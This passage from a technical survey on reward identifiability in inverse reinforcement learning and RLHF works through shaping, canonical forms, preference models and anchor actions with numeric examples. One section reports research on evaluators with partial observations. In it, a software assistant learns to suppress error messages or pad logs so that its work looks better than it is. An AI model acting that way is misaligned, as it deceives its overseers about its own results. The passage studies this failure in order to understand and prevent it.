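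In the first row, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make a choice of this kind, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is myopic. This assumption never conflicts with the data, because every choice of W fits equally well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same logarithmic reward to convert a class of policies into a class of rewards. It also extends the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

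The theorem implies that every policy that takes all actions with positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If the reward is unrestricted, no such policy in a single environment can therefore count as evidence against soft-optimality as a model of behaviour.

Boltzmann-rational policies leave the same kind of freedom. The most likely action in each state has an optimal advantage of zero, so β A⋆(s, a) is the logarithm of π(a | s) minus that of the highest action probability in the state. The observer can therefore calculate A⋆, and the reward is

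R(s, a) = A⋆(s, a) + V⋆(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), with the sum over s′

Here V⋆ is the unknown function, and two rewards with the same A⋆ again differ by shaping. Cao and colleagues considered only rewards of the form R(s, a). For rewards over transitions, Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. The same is true of a soft-optimal policy with known α.

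### Counting the free numbers

With S states and A actions, a reward over transitions has S·A·S numbers and a reduced reward has S·A. Shaping can change the reduced reward in S independent directions, one for each state's potential. Every nonzero potential changes the reduced reward, because shaping lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), and Vπ(s) would stay the same if the reduced reward did.

That leaves S·A − S = S(A − 1) numbers for behaviour to determine. Cao and colleagues point out that a policy has exactly this many independent numbers, because the A probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

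The next table includes an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the size that *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) uses for experiments on randomly generated environments.

| Quantity | Formula | 2 states, 2 actions | 32 states, 4 actions | 100 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition rewards | S·A·S | 8 | 4,096 | 100,000 |
| Reduced rewards | S·A | 4 | 128 | 1,000 |
| Directions of redistribution | S·A·(S − 1) | 4 | 3,968 | 99,000 |
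| Directions of shaping | S | 2 | 32 | 100 |
| Numbers that behaviour fixes | S(A − 1) | 2 | 96 | 900 |

In the environment with 32 states, a perfectly observed soft-optimal policy fixes 96 of 4,096 numbers, or about 2%. Nearly all of the remaining freedom is redistribution, which does not matter to a user who will stay in the same environment. Behaviour fixes three quarters of the 128 reduced rewards. This share is 1 − 1/A, where A is the number of actions, so it rises with the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states.

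These counts refer to independent combinations of rewards, and behaviour need not fix any individual entry. In the two-state example, it fixes two combinations:

¾ R(1, gamble) + ¼ R(2, gamble) − R(1, stay)

¼ R(1, gamble) + ¾ R(2, gamble) − R(2, stay)

Both equal 0.5 in every row of the table of soft values, although all four individual rewards vary.

### Choosing one representative

Equivalent rewards can look very different, so comparing two rewards entry by entry is of little use. A canonicalisation replaces each reward with its canonical form, a single representative chosen for the whole equivalence class. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues require a canonicalisation to be linear and to change a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.

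Their simplest rule is value-adjusted levelling. The user picks a policy π, computes its value function under R, and subtracts the part of the reward that this value function explains:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) − Vπ(s) + γ Σ τ(x | s, a) Vπ(x), with the sum over all next states x

The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so redistribution has no effect on it. Shaping has no effect either, because it also lowers Vπ by Φ, which cancels the change in the reward. The result is the advantage of each action relative to π.

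For the policy that always gambles, the values of the two states are 3 and 1:

| State | Action | Reduced reward | Value of the state | Discounted value of the next state | Levelled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | gamble | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | gamble | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The levelled reward is (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Its two nonzero entries are the two combinations that behaviour fixes, with their signs reversed. Levelling (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) or any other row of the table of soft values gives the same result.

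The representative depends on the policy. If π always stays, levelling the true reward gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the shaped reward from the earlier example. A comparison must therefore use the same policy for every reward. Using each reward's own optimal policy would not give a canonical form in this sense, because the policy would change with the reward and the rule would no longer be linear.

The representative is chosen by convention, and its entries are not estimates of what the demonstrator likes. For example, the levelled reward for staying in state 1 is negative, although the true reward is 1.

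Levelling can show whether two behavioural models lead to equivalent rewards. Suppose an agent gambles with probability 0.62 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, and α = β = 1. After levelling with the policy that always gambles, the rewards for staying are −0.5 in state 1 and −2.20 in state 2 if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and −0.59 and −2.11 if it is soft-optimal. Each model leaves two directions of shaping free and so allows a whole set of rewards, but no reward belongs to both sets.

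Another rule picks the smallest reward in each equivalence class, with size measured by a norm. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues call a canonical form minimal for a norm if no equivalent reward has a smaller norm. They prove that every weighted L2 norm (the square root of a weighted sum of squared rewards) has exactly one minimal form. This is because the equivalent rewards form a flat set, like a line or a plane, which has exactly one point closest to zero.

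Suppose the norm weights each squared reward by the probability of its transition. For a given average reward, the weighted sum of squares is smallest when every possible next state gives the same reward. Finding the potential that minimises the sum of the squared reduced rewards is then an ordinary least-squares problem. In the two-state example, the solution is Φ(1) = 2.5 and Φ(2) = 0.5, and the minimal form is (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Its sum of squares is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) and 5 for the true reward.

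Levelling with a policy that takes each action with probability 1/2 gives the same answer here, but in general the two rules differ. Levelling is often easier to use because it needs only the value function of one policy, which the user can estimate from samples without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Rewards with the same policy ordering

Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms used in practice often aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering of policies and not only the best one. An algorithm that stops early should then at least have moved towards policies that are better under the true reward.

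The policy ordering determines the reward up to redistribution, shaping and scale. The proof in Skalse's thesis relies on the geometry of occupancy measures. An occupancy measure has S·A entries, and the balance condition imposes one equation for each state, so all occupancy measures lie in a flat space with S(A − 1) dimensions. The occupancy measures of policies that take every action with positive probability fill an open region of that space. Each one therefore has others around it in every direction of the space, and comparing their policies tests the reward in all of those directions.

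J is a linear function of the occupancies. If two linear functions rank all points of an open region the same way, they must increase in the same direction, so J₂ = c J₁ + b for some constants c > 0 and b. Multiplying R₁ by c and then adding a suitable constant (a form of shaping) makes the two functions equal. The remaining question is when two rewards give every policy exactly the same J.

Shaping lowers J by the average potential of the start state, so J stays the same only if this average is zero. This condition is one equation in S potentials, which leaves S − 1 directions of shaping. Skalse confirms by counting dimensions that, apart from redistribution, no other change to the reward leaves J the same. A linear function on the space of occupancy measures has S(A − 1) slopes and one overall level. Knowing J for all policies therefore fixes S(A − 1) + 1 of the S·A degrees of freedom in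 the reduced reward, and S − 1 remain free.

The agent in the two-state example always starts in state 1, so Φ(1) must be zero, while Φ(2) can take any value. With Φ(2) = 4, the reduced reward becomes (1, 3, −2, −3). Gambling forever still has an expected return of 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 3, and the returns of the other two deterministic policies remain 2.67 and 2. In the environment with 32 states, 31 values of Φ are free in this way.

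The start distribution affects the values of J, but if all states are reachable, two rewards that give the same ordering for one start distribution do so for every start distribution.

The factor c also appears when the observer of a soft-optimal agent does not know α. Doubling both the reward and α leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer cannot determine the reward's scale. The rewards that remain possible are exactly those that rank policies as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate find that assuming the wrong α, or the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent, still leads to the right ranking. Any other error in either model, such as treating a soft-optimal agent as Boltzmann-rational, can lead to a reward that ranks policies incorrectly.

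Raising the payoff from 4 to 40 leaves the optimal policy the same but changes the ordering of other policies. Suppose one agent gambles three times out of four in state 1 and always gambles in state 2, while a second always gambles in state 1 and stays in state 2. The first agent has the higher true return, 2.8 against 2.67. With a payoff of 40, the second has the higher return, 26.7 against 24.4, because the larger payoff increases the loss from each missed gamble in state 1 relative to the loss from time wasted in state 2.

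### Rewards with the same optimal policies

Optimal policies allow a much larger set of rewards. Skalse and colleagues call the permitted changes optimality-preserving transformations. A change from R to R′ belongs to this class if some function ψ of states satisfies

R′(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s), with the sum over s′

for every state-action pair, and the two sides are equal exactly when a is optimal in s under R.

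The function ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward R′. In each state, at least one action reaches ψ(s) and none exceeds it, so ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution. The actions that reach the maximum are the optimal actions under R′, and by the condition they are the same as under R.

Writing the shortfall as a penalty d(s, a) makes the freedom easier to see:

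R′(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) − d(s, a)

One can construct such a reward by choosing any values for ψ, setting the penalty to zero for every optimal action and choosing any positive penalty for every other action. The terms with ψ are potential shaping, and the penalties are the negated optimal advantages. A soft-optimal policy with known α determines every penalty, and the policy ordering determines the penalties up to a common factor. The optimal policies determine only which penalties are zero.

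If each state has a single optimal action, there are S free values of ψ and S(A − 1) free positive penalties. These add up to S·A, the total number of reduced rewards, so the rewards with this optimal policy fill a region of full dimension. In the environment with 32 states, the region has 128 dimensions, compared with 32 for the rewards that share a soft-optimal policy and 33 for those that share a policy ordering. Optimal behaviour constrains the reduced reward only through inequalities and does not determine any of its values.

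If a state has two optimal actions, both penalties must be zero. Each such tie gives one exact equation and removes one dimension.

The next table compares four rewards with the true one. The penalties are those for staying in each state, measured against always gambling.

| Reward vector | Penalties in states 1 and 2 | Same soft-optimal policy | Same ordering | Same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
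| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| (2, 4, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 20, 0, 0) | 14 and 5 | no | no | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | no | no | no |

In the third row, the payoff is 40. A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 would then gamble more than 99% of the time in both states, so we could easily tell 40 from 4 by its behaviour. An optimal agent always gambles, whether the payoff is 4 or 40.

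The zero reward fails the condition because staying is also optimal under it. But an observer who sees only that an agent always gambles cannot rule out the zero reward, since the agent may be breaking ties in favour of gambling. Skalse and colleagues therefore state their theorem for an observer who knows all the optimal policies, or who watches an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability. If the observer knows only that the observed actions are optimal, the other penalties may also be zero, so the set of possible rewards also includes the boundary of the region.

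Because the region is large, optimal behaviour reveals little about the reward, but a policy can also stay optimal despite errors in the reward. In the two-state example, always gambling is the only optimal policy whenever both penalties are positive. An error of at most ε in each reduced reward changes each penalty by at most 2ε. The true penalties are 0.5, so a learned reward gives the right optimal policy if each of its four entries is off by less than 0.25.

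## What demonstrations, scores and comparisons each reveal

A learner usually starts with a record of what someone did, ratings of past behaviour or choices between alternatives, rather than a complete policy. Each kind of data is compatible with a different set of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues compare these sets by grouping reward functions separately for each data source. Two reward functions belong to the same group if even unlimited data from that source could not distinguish them.

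The intended use of a reward also sorts reward functions into groups. If the user wants an optimal policy, two rewards belong to the same group when they have the same optimal policies. The ambiguity left by a data source is harmless for a given use when any two rewards that the source cannot distinguish belong to the same group for that use.

In three versions of the two-state example, winning the gamble from state 1 gives a reward of 4, 40 or 1.5. The soft-optimal policy is different in each version, so data on it distinguish all three. An optimal agent gambles in state 1 if the reward is 4 or 40 and stays if it is 1.5. Watching an optimal agent is therefore enough to find an optimal policy but not to rank all policies, because the ranking of some policies depends on whether the reward is 4 or 40.

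The same test ranks data sources. One source is at least as informative as another if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other. Some pairs can't be ranked. For example, a Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution, with no ambiguity from shaping, while the exact returns of whole trajectories leave ambiguity from some kinds of shaping but none from redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources that can't be ranked always narrows down the reward more than either one alone. In the two-state example, the Q-function and the returns together determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

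### Demonstrations

A long enough log of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior reveals as much about its reward as its policy does, except in states the agent can't reach from the start, where the log doesn't constrain the reward at all.

An optimal agent may also avoid states that it could reach. Suppose again that a gamble from state 1 reaches state 2 only one time in ten. The agent then stays in state 1 forever, and its log contains one state and one action. This log still limits the rewards in state 2, because a high enough reward there would have made the gamble worthwhile. If the other reduced rewards have their true values, the reward for staying in state 2 can be anything below 7 per step. At 7, state 2 would be worth 14, and gambling from state 1 would be worth 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14) = 2, the same as staying in state 1. A reward of 50 per step in state 2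 also fits the log, but only if the average reward for gambling from state 1 is below −3.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that takes every optimal action with some probability. In the states it visits, the observed actions must be exactly the optimal ones. In unvisited states, any action may be optimal, but the rewards for leaving the visited states must offset the value of the unvisited ones.

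### Scores

If a rater scores every fragment of behaviour with its exact return, the scores determine the reward of every possible transition, because a fragment can be a single transition, whose return is its reward. The rater also sees the gamble's outcome, so the scores can distinguish the payoffs (0, 4) from (10, −6), which no demonstration can do.

Scores for whole trajectories from the start leave slightly more of the reward undetermined. Suppose two rewards give every such trajectory the same return. If a trajectory begins with a particular n-step route to a reachable state s, its return is the return of the route plus γⁿ times the return of the rest. The route is the same for every continuation, so the returns of a continuation under the two rewards can differ only by a fixed amount that depends on s. That amount is a potential, and it is zero in the start states because the route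 there is empty.

In the two-state example, Φ(2) can therefore take any value. With Φ(2) = 4, the reward for winning the gamble from state 1 is 6 instead of 4, but the reward is −2 for each later step that ends in state 2 and −4 for a gamble that leads back to state 1. An agent that wins and then stays in state 2 forever still has a discounted return of 6 − 2 = 4.

### Choices with and without noise

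The Bradley–Terry model can include a factor β that measures how sharply choices respond to the difference between the returns. If people choose the first fragment with probability p, the difference is

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, a fragment is chosen over another 73% of the time if its return is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher. Skalse and colleagues use this relationship to recover the reward of each transition by comparing the transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Noisy choices between fragments therefore reveal as much about the reward as exact scores do.

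Comparing fragments of different lengths can serve the same purpose as comparing fragments with an empty one, which nobody asks people to do. Staying once in state 1 returns 1 and staying twice returns 1.5. Adding a constant c to every reward would raise the first return by c and the second by 1.5c, which would change the choices. If people compare only single transitions, their choices don't determine the constant, but this is harmless in an environment that never ends. Skalse and colleagues leave other limits on fragment length to future work.

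Noisy choices between whole trajectories reveal the return of every trajectory, up to one constant shared by all of them. Adding potential shaping to the reward therefore doesn't change the choice probabilities if the potential is the same in every start state.

A person who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does. In the two-state example, an unerring person's comparisons of single steps show that winning the gamble is better than staying and that staying is better than losing, but not by how much. A reward of 1.5 for winning gives the same order as a reward of 4. With 1.5, the gamble's average reward is only 0.75, so an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in state 1 and gets a true return of 2 instead of 3. A noisy person's mistakes give information about the size of the difference because they become rarer as it grows. Such a person would prefer a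 win to a stay 95% of the time if the reward for winning is 4, and 62% of the time if it is 1.5.

Longer fragments can make up for the missing noise. Losing the gamble twice and then winning returns 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as staying once. A perfect judge is indifferent between the two, which shows that the payoff is four times the reward for staying. When no such exact match is available, sequences of stays and lost gambles with returns such as 1, 1.25 and 1.5 can bracket the payoff's value as closely as needed.

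Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless choices between trajectory fragments never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments these choices determine everything else about the reward, but in others they determine only the order of the rewards and which ones are zero. Their example of the second kind has a single action, which moves from the first state to the second and then stays there with a reward of zero. Any positive reward for the first step produces the same choices. Their paper leaves open exactly which rewards are compatible with noiseless choices between whole trajectories.

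Choices between lotteries can measure differences in return even when the choices contain no noise. Suppose one option is to stay in state 1 forever, for a return of 2. The other is a lottery that gives, with probability q, a win on the first gamble followed by staying in state 2, for a return of 4, and otherwise an endless series of losses, for a return of 0. A person who maximises expected return is indifferent at q = 1/2. If the winning outcome had a return of 40, the person would be indifferent at q = 1/20. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, such choices determine the returns up to a positive factor and an added constant. A policy is also a lottery over trajectories, but the environment sets the odds of its gambles. Comparing arbitrary lotteries can therefore detect redistribution that comparing policies cannot.

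The next table lists what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data, apart from the rewards of transitions that cannot occur. The last column shows whether the data are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

| Data | What remains free | Enough for an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal trajectories, α known | Redistribution and any shaping | yes |
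| Optimal trajectories | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in visited states | yes |
| Exact returns of fragments | Nothing | yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in start states | yes |
| Noisy choices between fragments, β known | Nothing | yes |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories, β known | Shaping with equal potential in all start states | yes |
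| Noiseless choices between fragments | Scale, and in some environments all but the order and the zeros | not always |
| Noiseless choices between whole trajectories | Scale, shaping with equal potential in all start states, and sometimes more | not always |
| Choices between lotteries | Scale and shaping with equal potential in all start states | yes |

The demonstrations in the first two rows don't determine how reward is distributed among successor states, so a reward inferred from them is no longer guaranteed to give an optimal policy if the transition probabilities change. A reward inferred from scores, noisy choices or lotteries keeps that guarantee for transitions that the data cover, because it can differ from the true reward there only by shaping and scaling, which don't change the optimal policy in the new environment.

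### How much depends on the noise

The 73% means a difference of 1 only if β is 1. If β is 2, it means a difference of 0.5. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person's choices with a set of reward weights and a temperature, which plays the role of 1/β. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights to add up to 1. An unknown β therefore doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy, just as an unknown α doesn't matter in demonstrations.

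The Bradley–Terry model uses Gumbel errors, while the older Thurstone model uses normally distributed ones. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference that produces a 99.9% preference is 6.9 times the difference that produces a 73% preference. Under Thurstone with equal variances, it is 5.0 times as large. An observer who knows the exact probabilities but uses the wrong model therefore gets the ratios between reward differences wrong, and these ratios determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

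If a person's error rate does not depend on how much two options differ in return, their comparisons reveal only which return is higher, not by how much. For example, a person who picks the worse option one time in ten does so whether the gap is small or large, so the data cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows both the attention and the default to differ from pair to pair, where a default is a pull towards one option that does not come from its reward. The log-odds of a choice are then

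log(p / (1 − p)) = attention × (reward difference) + default

A 73% preference for A over B has log-odds of 1. It fits a case where A is better by 1, with full attention and no default. It fits equally well if B is better by 2, attention is 0.5 and the default favours A by 2. The paper proves that any reward can fit the choice probabilities in this way, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help. Without defaults, the choices reveal the order of the rewards. But if attention can still differ for each pair, they don't reveal the size of the differences, and noisy choices are no more informative than noiseless ones.

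All these results also assume that people judge each pair often enough for its exact choice probability to be known. If a person judges a pair 100 times and chooses one option 73 times, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 1.4. If the true difference is 7, there is about a 90% chance that the person will choose the better option all 100 times, in which case the data set no upper limit on the difference. Large differences are therefore the hardest to measure. For example, it is practically impossible to tell a payoff of 40 from a payoff of 60 by asking people to compare each with a payoff of 1.

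### Reward models for language models

Developers usually ask people to compare a language model's answers to the same prompt. Each prompt is a start state, so these comparisons don't link one start state to another. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding any term b(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward leaves every preference unchanged. If the answers to one prompt score 2 and 1 and the answers to another score 7 and 6, the scores are not evidence that the second pair is better.

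This freedom does not affect the usual way of training on the scores. Developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, and the best policy is

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x)

where η is the weight of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prompt-only term multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows how it works. Solving the formula for r gives η log(π/π₀) plus the unknown term η log Z(x), which disappears from the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

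The free term b(x) matters when the absolute level of a score has a meaning. Latham and Moharrami study a policy that must keep the expected reward of a protected group above a minimum. Comparisons cannot show whether the policy meets this condition, because b(x) can raise or lower the group's welfare without changing any choice. The developer could instead require an improvement over the reference model, which makes b(x) irrelevant. But a policy could meet that requirement and still serve the group badly if the reference model served it worse.

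Even within a prompt, comparisons determine the difference in reward between two answers only if they link those answers, directly or through others. Suppose people prefer answer A to B and answer C to D, each 73% of the time, and nobody compares across the two pairs. A's reward is then 1 higher than B's, and C's is 1 higher than D's, but A could be far better or far worse than D. A comparison of B with C would link all four. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition for a finite dataset, which is that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected. This means that for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that beat one from the other group at least once.

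Comparison data do not constrain the score of an answer that nobody compared. A reward model still assigns it one, based on the model's assumptions about how answers resemble each other. Latham and Moharrami make such an assumption explicit by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Comparisons then determine all the weights if the feature differences between compared answers span the feature space. If both answers in every pair had the same length, for example, the comparisons could not determine the weight on length, however many pairs people judged. Latham and Moharrami give no guarantee for answers that the reference model never produces. Rawat concludes that Bradley–Terry and DPO identify reward differences only on the comparisons that the data cover.

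### Learned variance and anchors

The Bradley–Terry model has trouble with disagreement. If half of the annotators love an answer and half hate it, the model can only bring its score close to that of the alternative, as it would for two answers of equal quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first answer is

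P(first preferred) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is here the cumulative normal distribution and not a potential. Bradley–Terry fixes the amount of noise, which gives the reward a unit. A model that learns the noise has no such unit. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged, as does adding a constant to all means.

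Their remedy is a second kind of label. For individual answers, a judge says whether the quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal quantiles of the two pass rates. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. An answer that passes them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2, which indicates more disagreement. One threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

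If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, the anchors also remove the prompt-only term. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from external reward models or language models acting as judges. An external model fitted only to comparisons within prompts has its own arbitrary prompt terms, which carry over to the anchors. Even so, the method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets whose annotators disagreed, and it also improved the language models trained on its rewards.

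### When people judge by what comes next

The formulas above assume that people add up the rewards in the fragment they see. But a chess player shown a few moves is more likely to ask who is now winning. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three accounts of what people evaluate. The partial return counts only the rewards in the fragment. The cumulative advantage, which Knox and colleagues proposed, adds up the advantages of the actions taken. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value the person expects from the final state onwards.

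Suppose people in the two-state example use the bootstrapped return and know the optimal values, 3 and 1. They judge a single step by its reward plus half the value of the next state. A win then scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and a stay in state 1 scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so they prefer the win 88% of the time, rather than the 95% that comparing rewards alone would give. A learner that assumes partial returns mistakes these scores for rewards. Its reduced reward is (2.5, 3, 0.5, 1), which is the optimal Q-function. An agent that maximises this reward counts the future twice, so staying in state 1 forever is exactly as good under it as gambling forever. If people overrate state 1 even slightly, staying becomes the only optimal choice in state 1 under the learned reward, and the agent's true return drops from 3 to 2.

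Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations of judgement and assumption lead to a reward that ranks policies correctly, given unlimited data:

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Advantage, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
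| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The second row holds because advantages measured against a fixed policy are a levelled version of the true reward, so an agent can use them as rewards in the same environment. If the beliefs about the environment are wrong, the advantages are those of a different environment and no longer rank policies correctly in the real one.

One way to address this problem is to fit a reward function and a value function to the choices together. The value function captures the person's expectations, even if they are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons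 to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning is faster when both options in a pair end in the same state, because the expected future then cancels out. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment does not test whether real people do.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An evaluator who sees that the agent gambled but not where it landed has to guess the outcome. If the evaluator thinks both outcomes are equally likely, a single gamble from state 1 appears to be worth 2, whether the payoffs are (0, 4) or (10, −6). Comparisons therefore no longer rule out this redistribution of reward when the outcome is hidden. If the evaluator believes that three gambles in four succeed, the gamble appears to be worth 3 under the true payoffs, and the learned reward is also too high.

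Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who see only part of each behaviour and choose between behaviours by the return they expect given what they saw. A learner that ignores the hidden part then rewards policies for looking good. In the failure they call deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly optimal one, and the evaluator overestimates its return by more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates a policy's return by less than that of the truly optimal one, but the policy's true return is lower. They prove that if the state alone determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it.

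Two examples involve a software assistant whose evaluator reads a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages when it installs a package. If the evaluator rarely suspects this, suppressing errors earns the highest learned reward. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

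The learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator believes after each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's choices then determine the return function up to a constant and a set of possible changes to the returns, which they call the ambiguity. This set contains every change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. In the second example, the set contains only the zero change, so the choices determine the returns up to a constant. In the first, a successful installation looks the same with and without suppressed errors. The choices therefore determine only an average over the two cases, and a reward that strongly favours suppression is still consistent with them. Unlike shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is optimal.

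In four simulated cases based on these examples, the method that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the optimal policy in three, while the standard method never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, since their theory left the return ambiguous in that case. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which may differ between evaluators. Another option is to combine many cheap judgements of partial views with some expensive judgements of the full behaviour. In the gambling example, comparisons that show where the agent landed would again distinguish (0, 4) from (10, −6).

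## Assumptions and extra environments that narrow the set

Perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal agent's policy still leaves one number per state undetermined in the reduced reward. This doesn't matter if the user applies the learned reward only in the environment where the agent acted. To predict behaviour in a new environment, the user must either assume something about the reward or observe the agent under different conditions.

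Most of the methods below look for a reward of the form R(s, a). They assume that each state-action pair has the same average reward in every environment, which fails if the reward depends on the next state and the transition probabilities differ between environments. The agents in the examples are soft-optimal with α = 1, unless stated otherwise.

### Anchor actions

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, which Kang uses as an example, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, and the assumption supplies it.

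Kang restates Magnac and Thesmar's proof that the rest of the reward follows. Let a₀ be the anchor, with a reward of 0. The first step inverts the choice probabilities:

log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)

The second step finds the soft values W. The anchor pays nothing, so its Q-value is the discounted value of the next state. It also equals W(s) + log π(a₀ | s), and therefore

W(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a₀) W(s′), with the sum over s′

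This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor and receives −log π(a₀ | s) at each step. It has only one solution. The third step uses W to compute the anchor's Q-value, then all the others, and finally the reward, which is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average of W over next states.

In the two-state example, let staying be the anchor. The agent stays with probability 0.38 in both states, and −log 0.38 is 0.97. Staying leads back to the same state, so W(s) = 0.97 + 0.5 W(s), which gives W = 1.95 in both states. The Q-values are 0.97 for staying and 1.47 for gambling, and subtracting the discounted value of 0.97 leaves rewards of 0 and 0.5. The recovered reward vector, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), rewards gambling equally in both states, although only state 1 actually gives a reward.

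In the original environment this is harmless, because the recovered reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping. Now suppose staying in state 2 leads to state 1, still with a reward of 0. The next table shows the optimal policy under each reward and that policy's value under the true reward.

| Reward vector | Best action in state 1 | Best action in state 2 | True values of states 1 and 2 |
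|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0), true | gamble | stay | 3.2 and 1.6 |
| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), anchored | gamble | gamble | 3 and 1 |

Staying in state 2 now always returns the agent to the rewarding state. Under the anchored reward, both states have the same value, so the agent has no reason to go back and takes the 0.5 reward for gambling instead.

Assuming a reward of 0 for staying causes an error here because the true reward is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 2. If the true reward were 1 in both states, the assumption would lower every reward by 1 and change no decision in any environment. A user therefore needs an action whose reward is the same in every state or differs by known amounts. With the correct rewards of 1 and 0 for staying, the same three steps give (1, 2, 0, 0).

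Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong anchor fits behaviour perfectly but can still mispredict it elsewhere. The first remark explains the second. Every anchor fits, so a good fit is no evidence for the chosen one, and the choice has to be justified from outside the data.

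Some predictions are correct even when the anchor is wrong. Suppose the transition probabilities stay the same but staying in state 1 earns a bonus of 1. The true reward becomes (2, 2, 0, 0) and the anchored reward becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). They still differ only by shaping, and an optimal agent stays in state 1 under both.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different assumption is that all actions in a state have the same reward. The agent then prefers one action to another only because of where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward can explain a policy exactly when some function v of states satisfies

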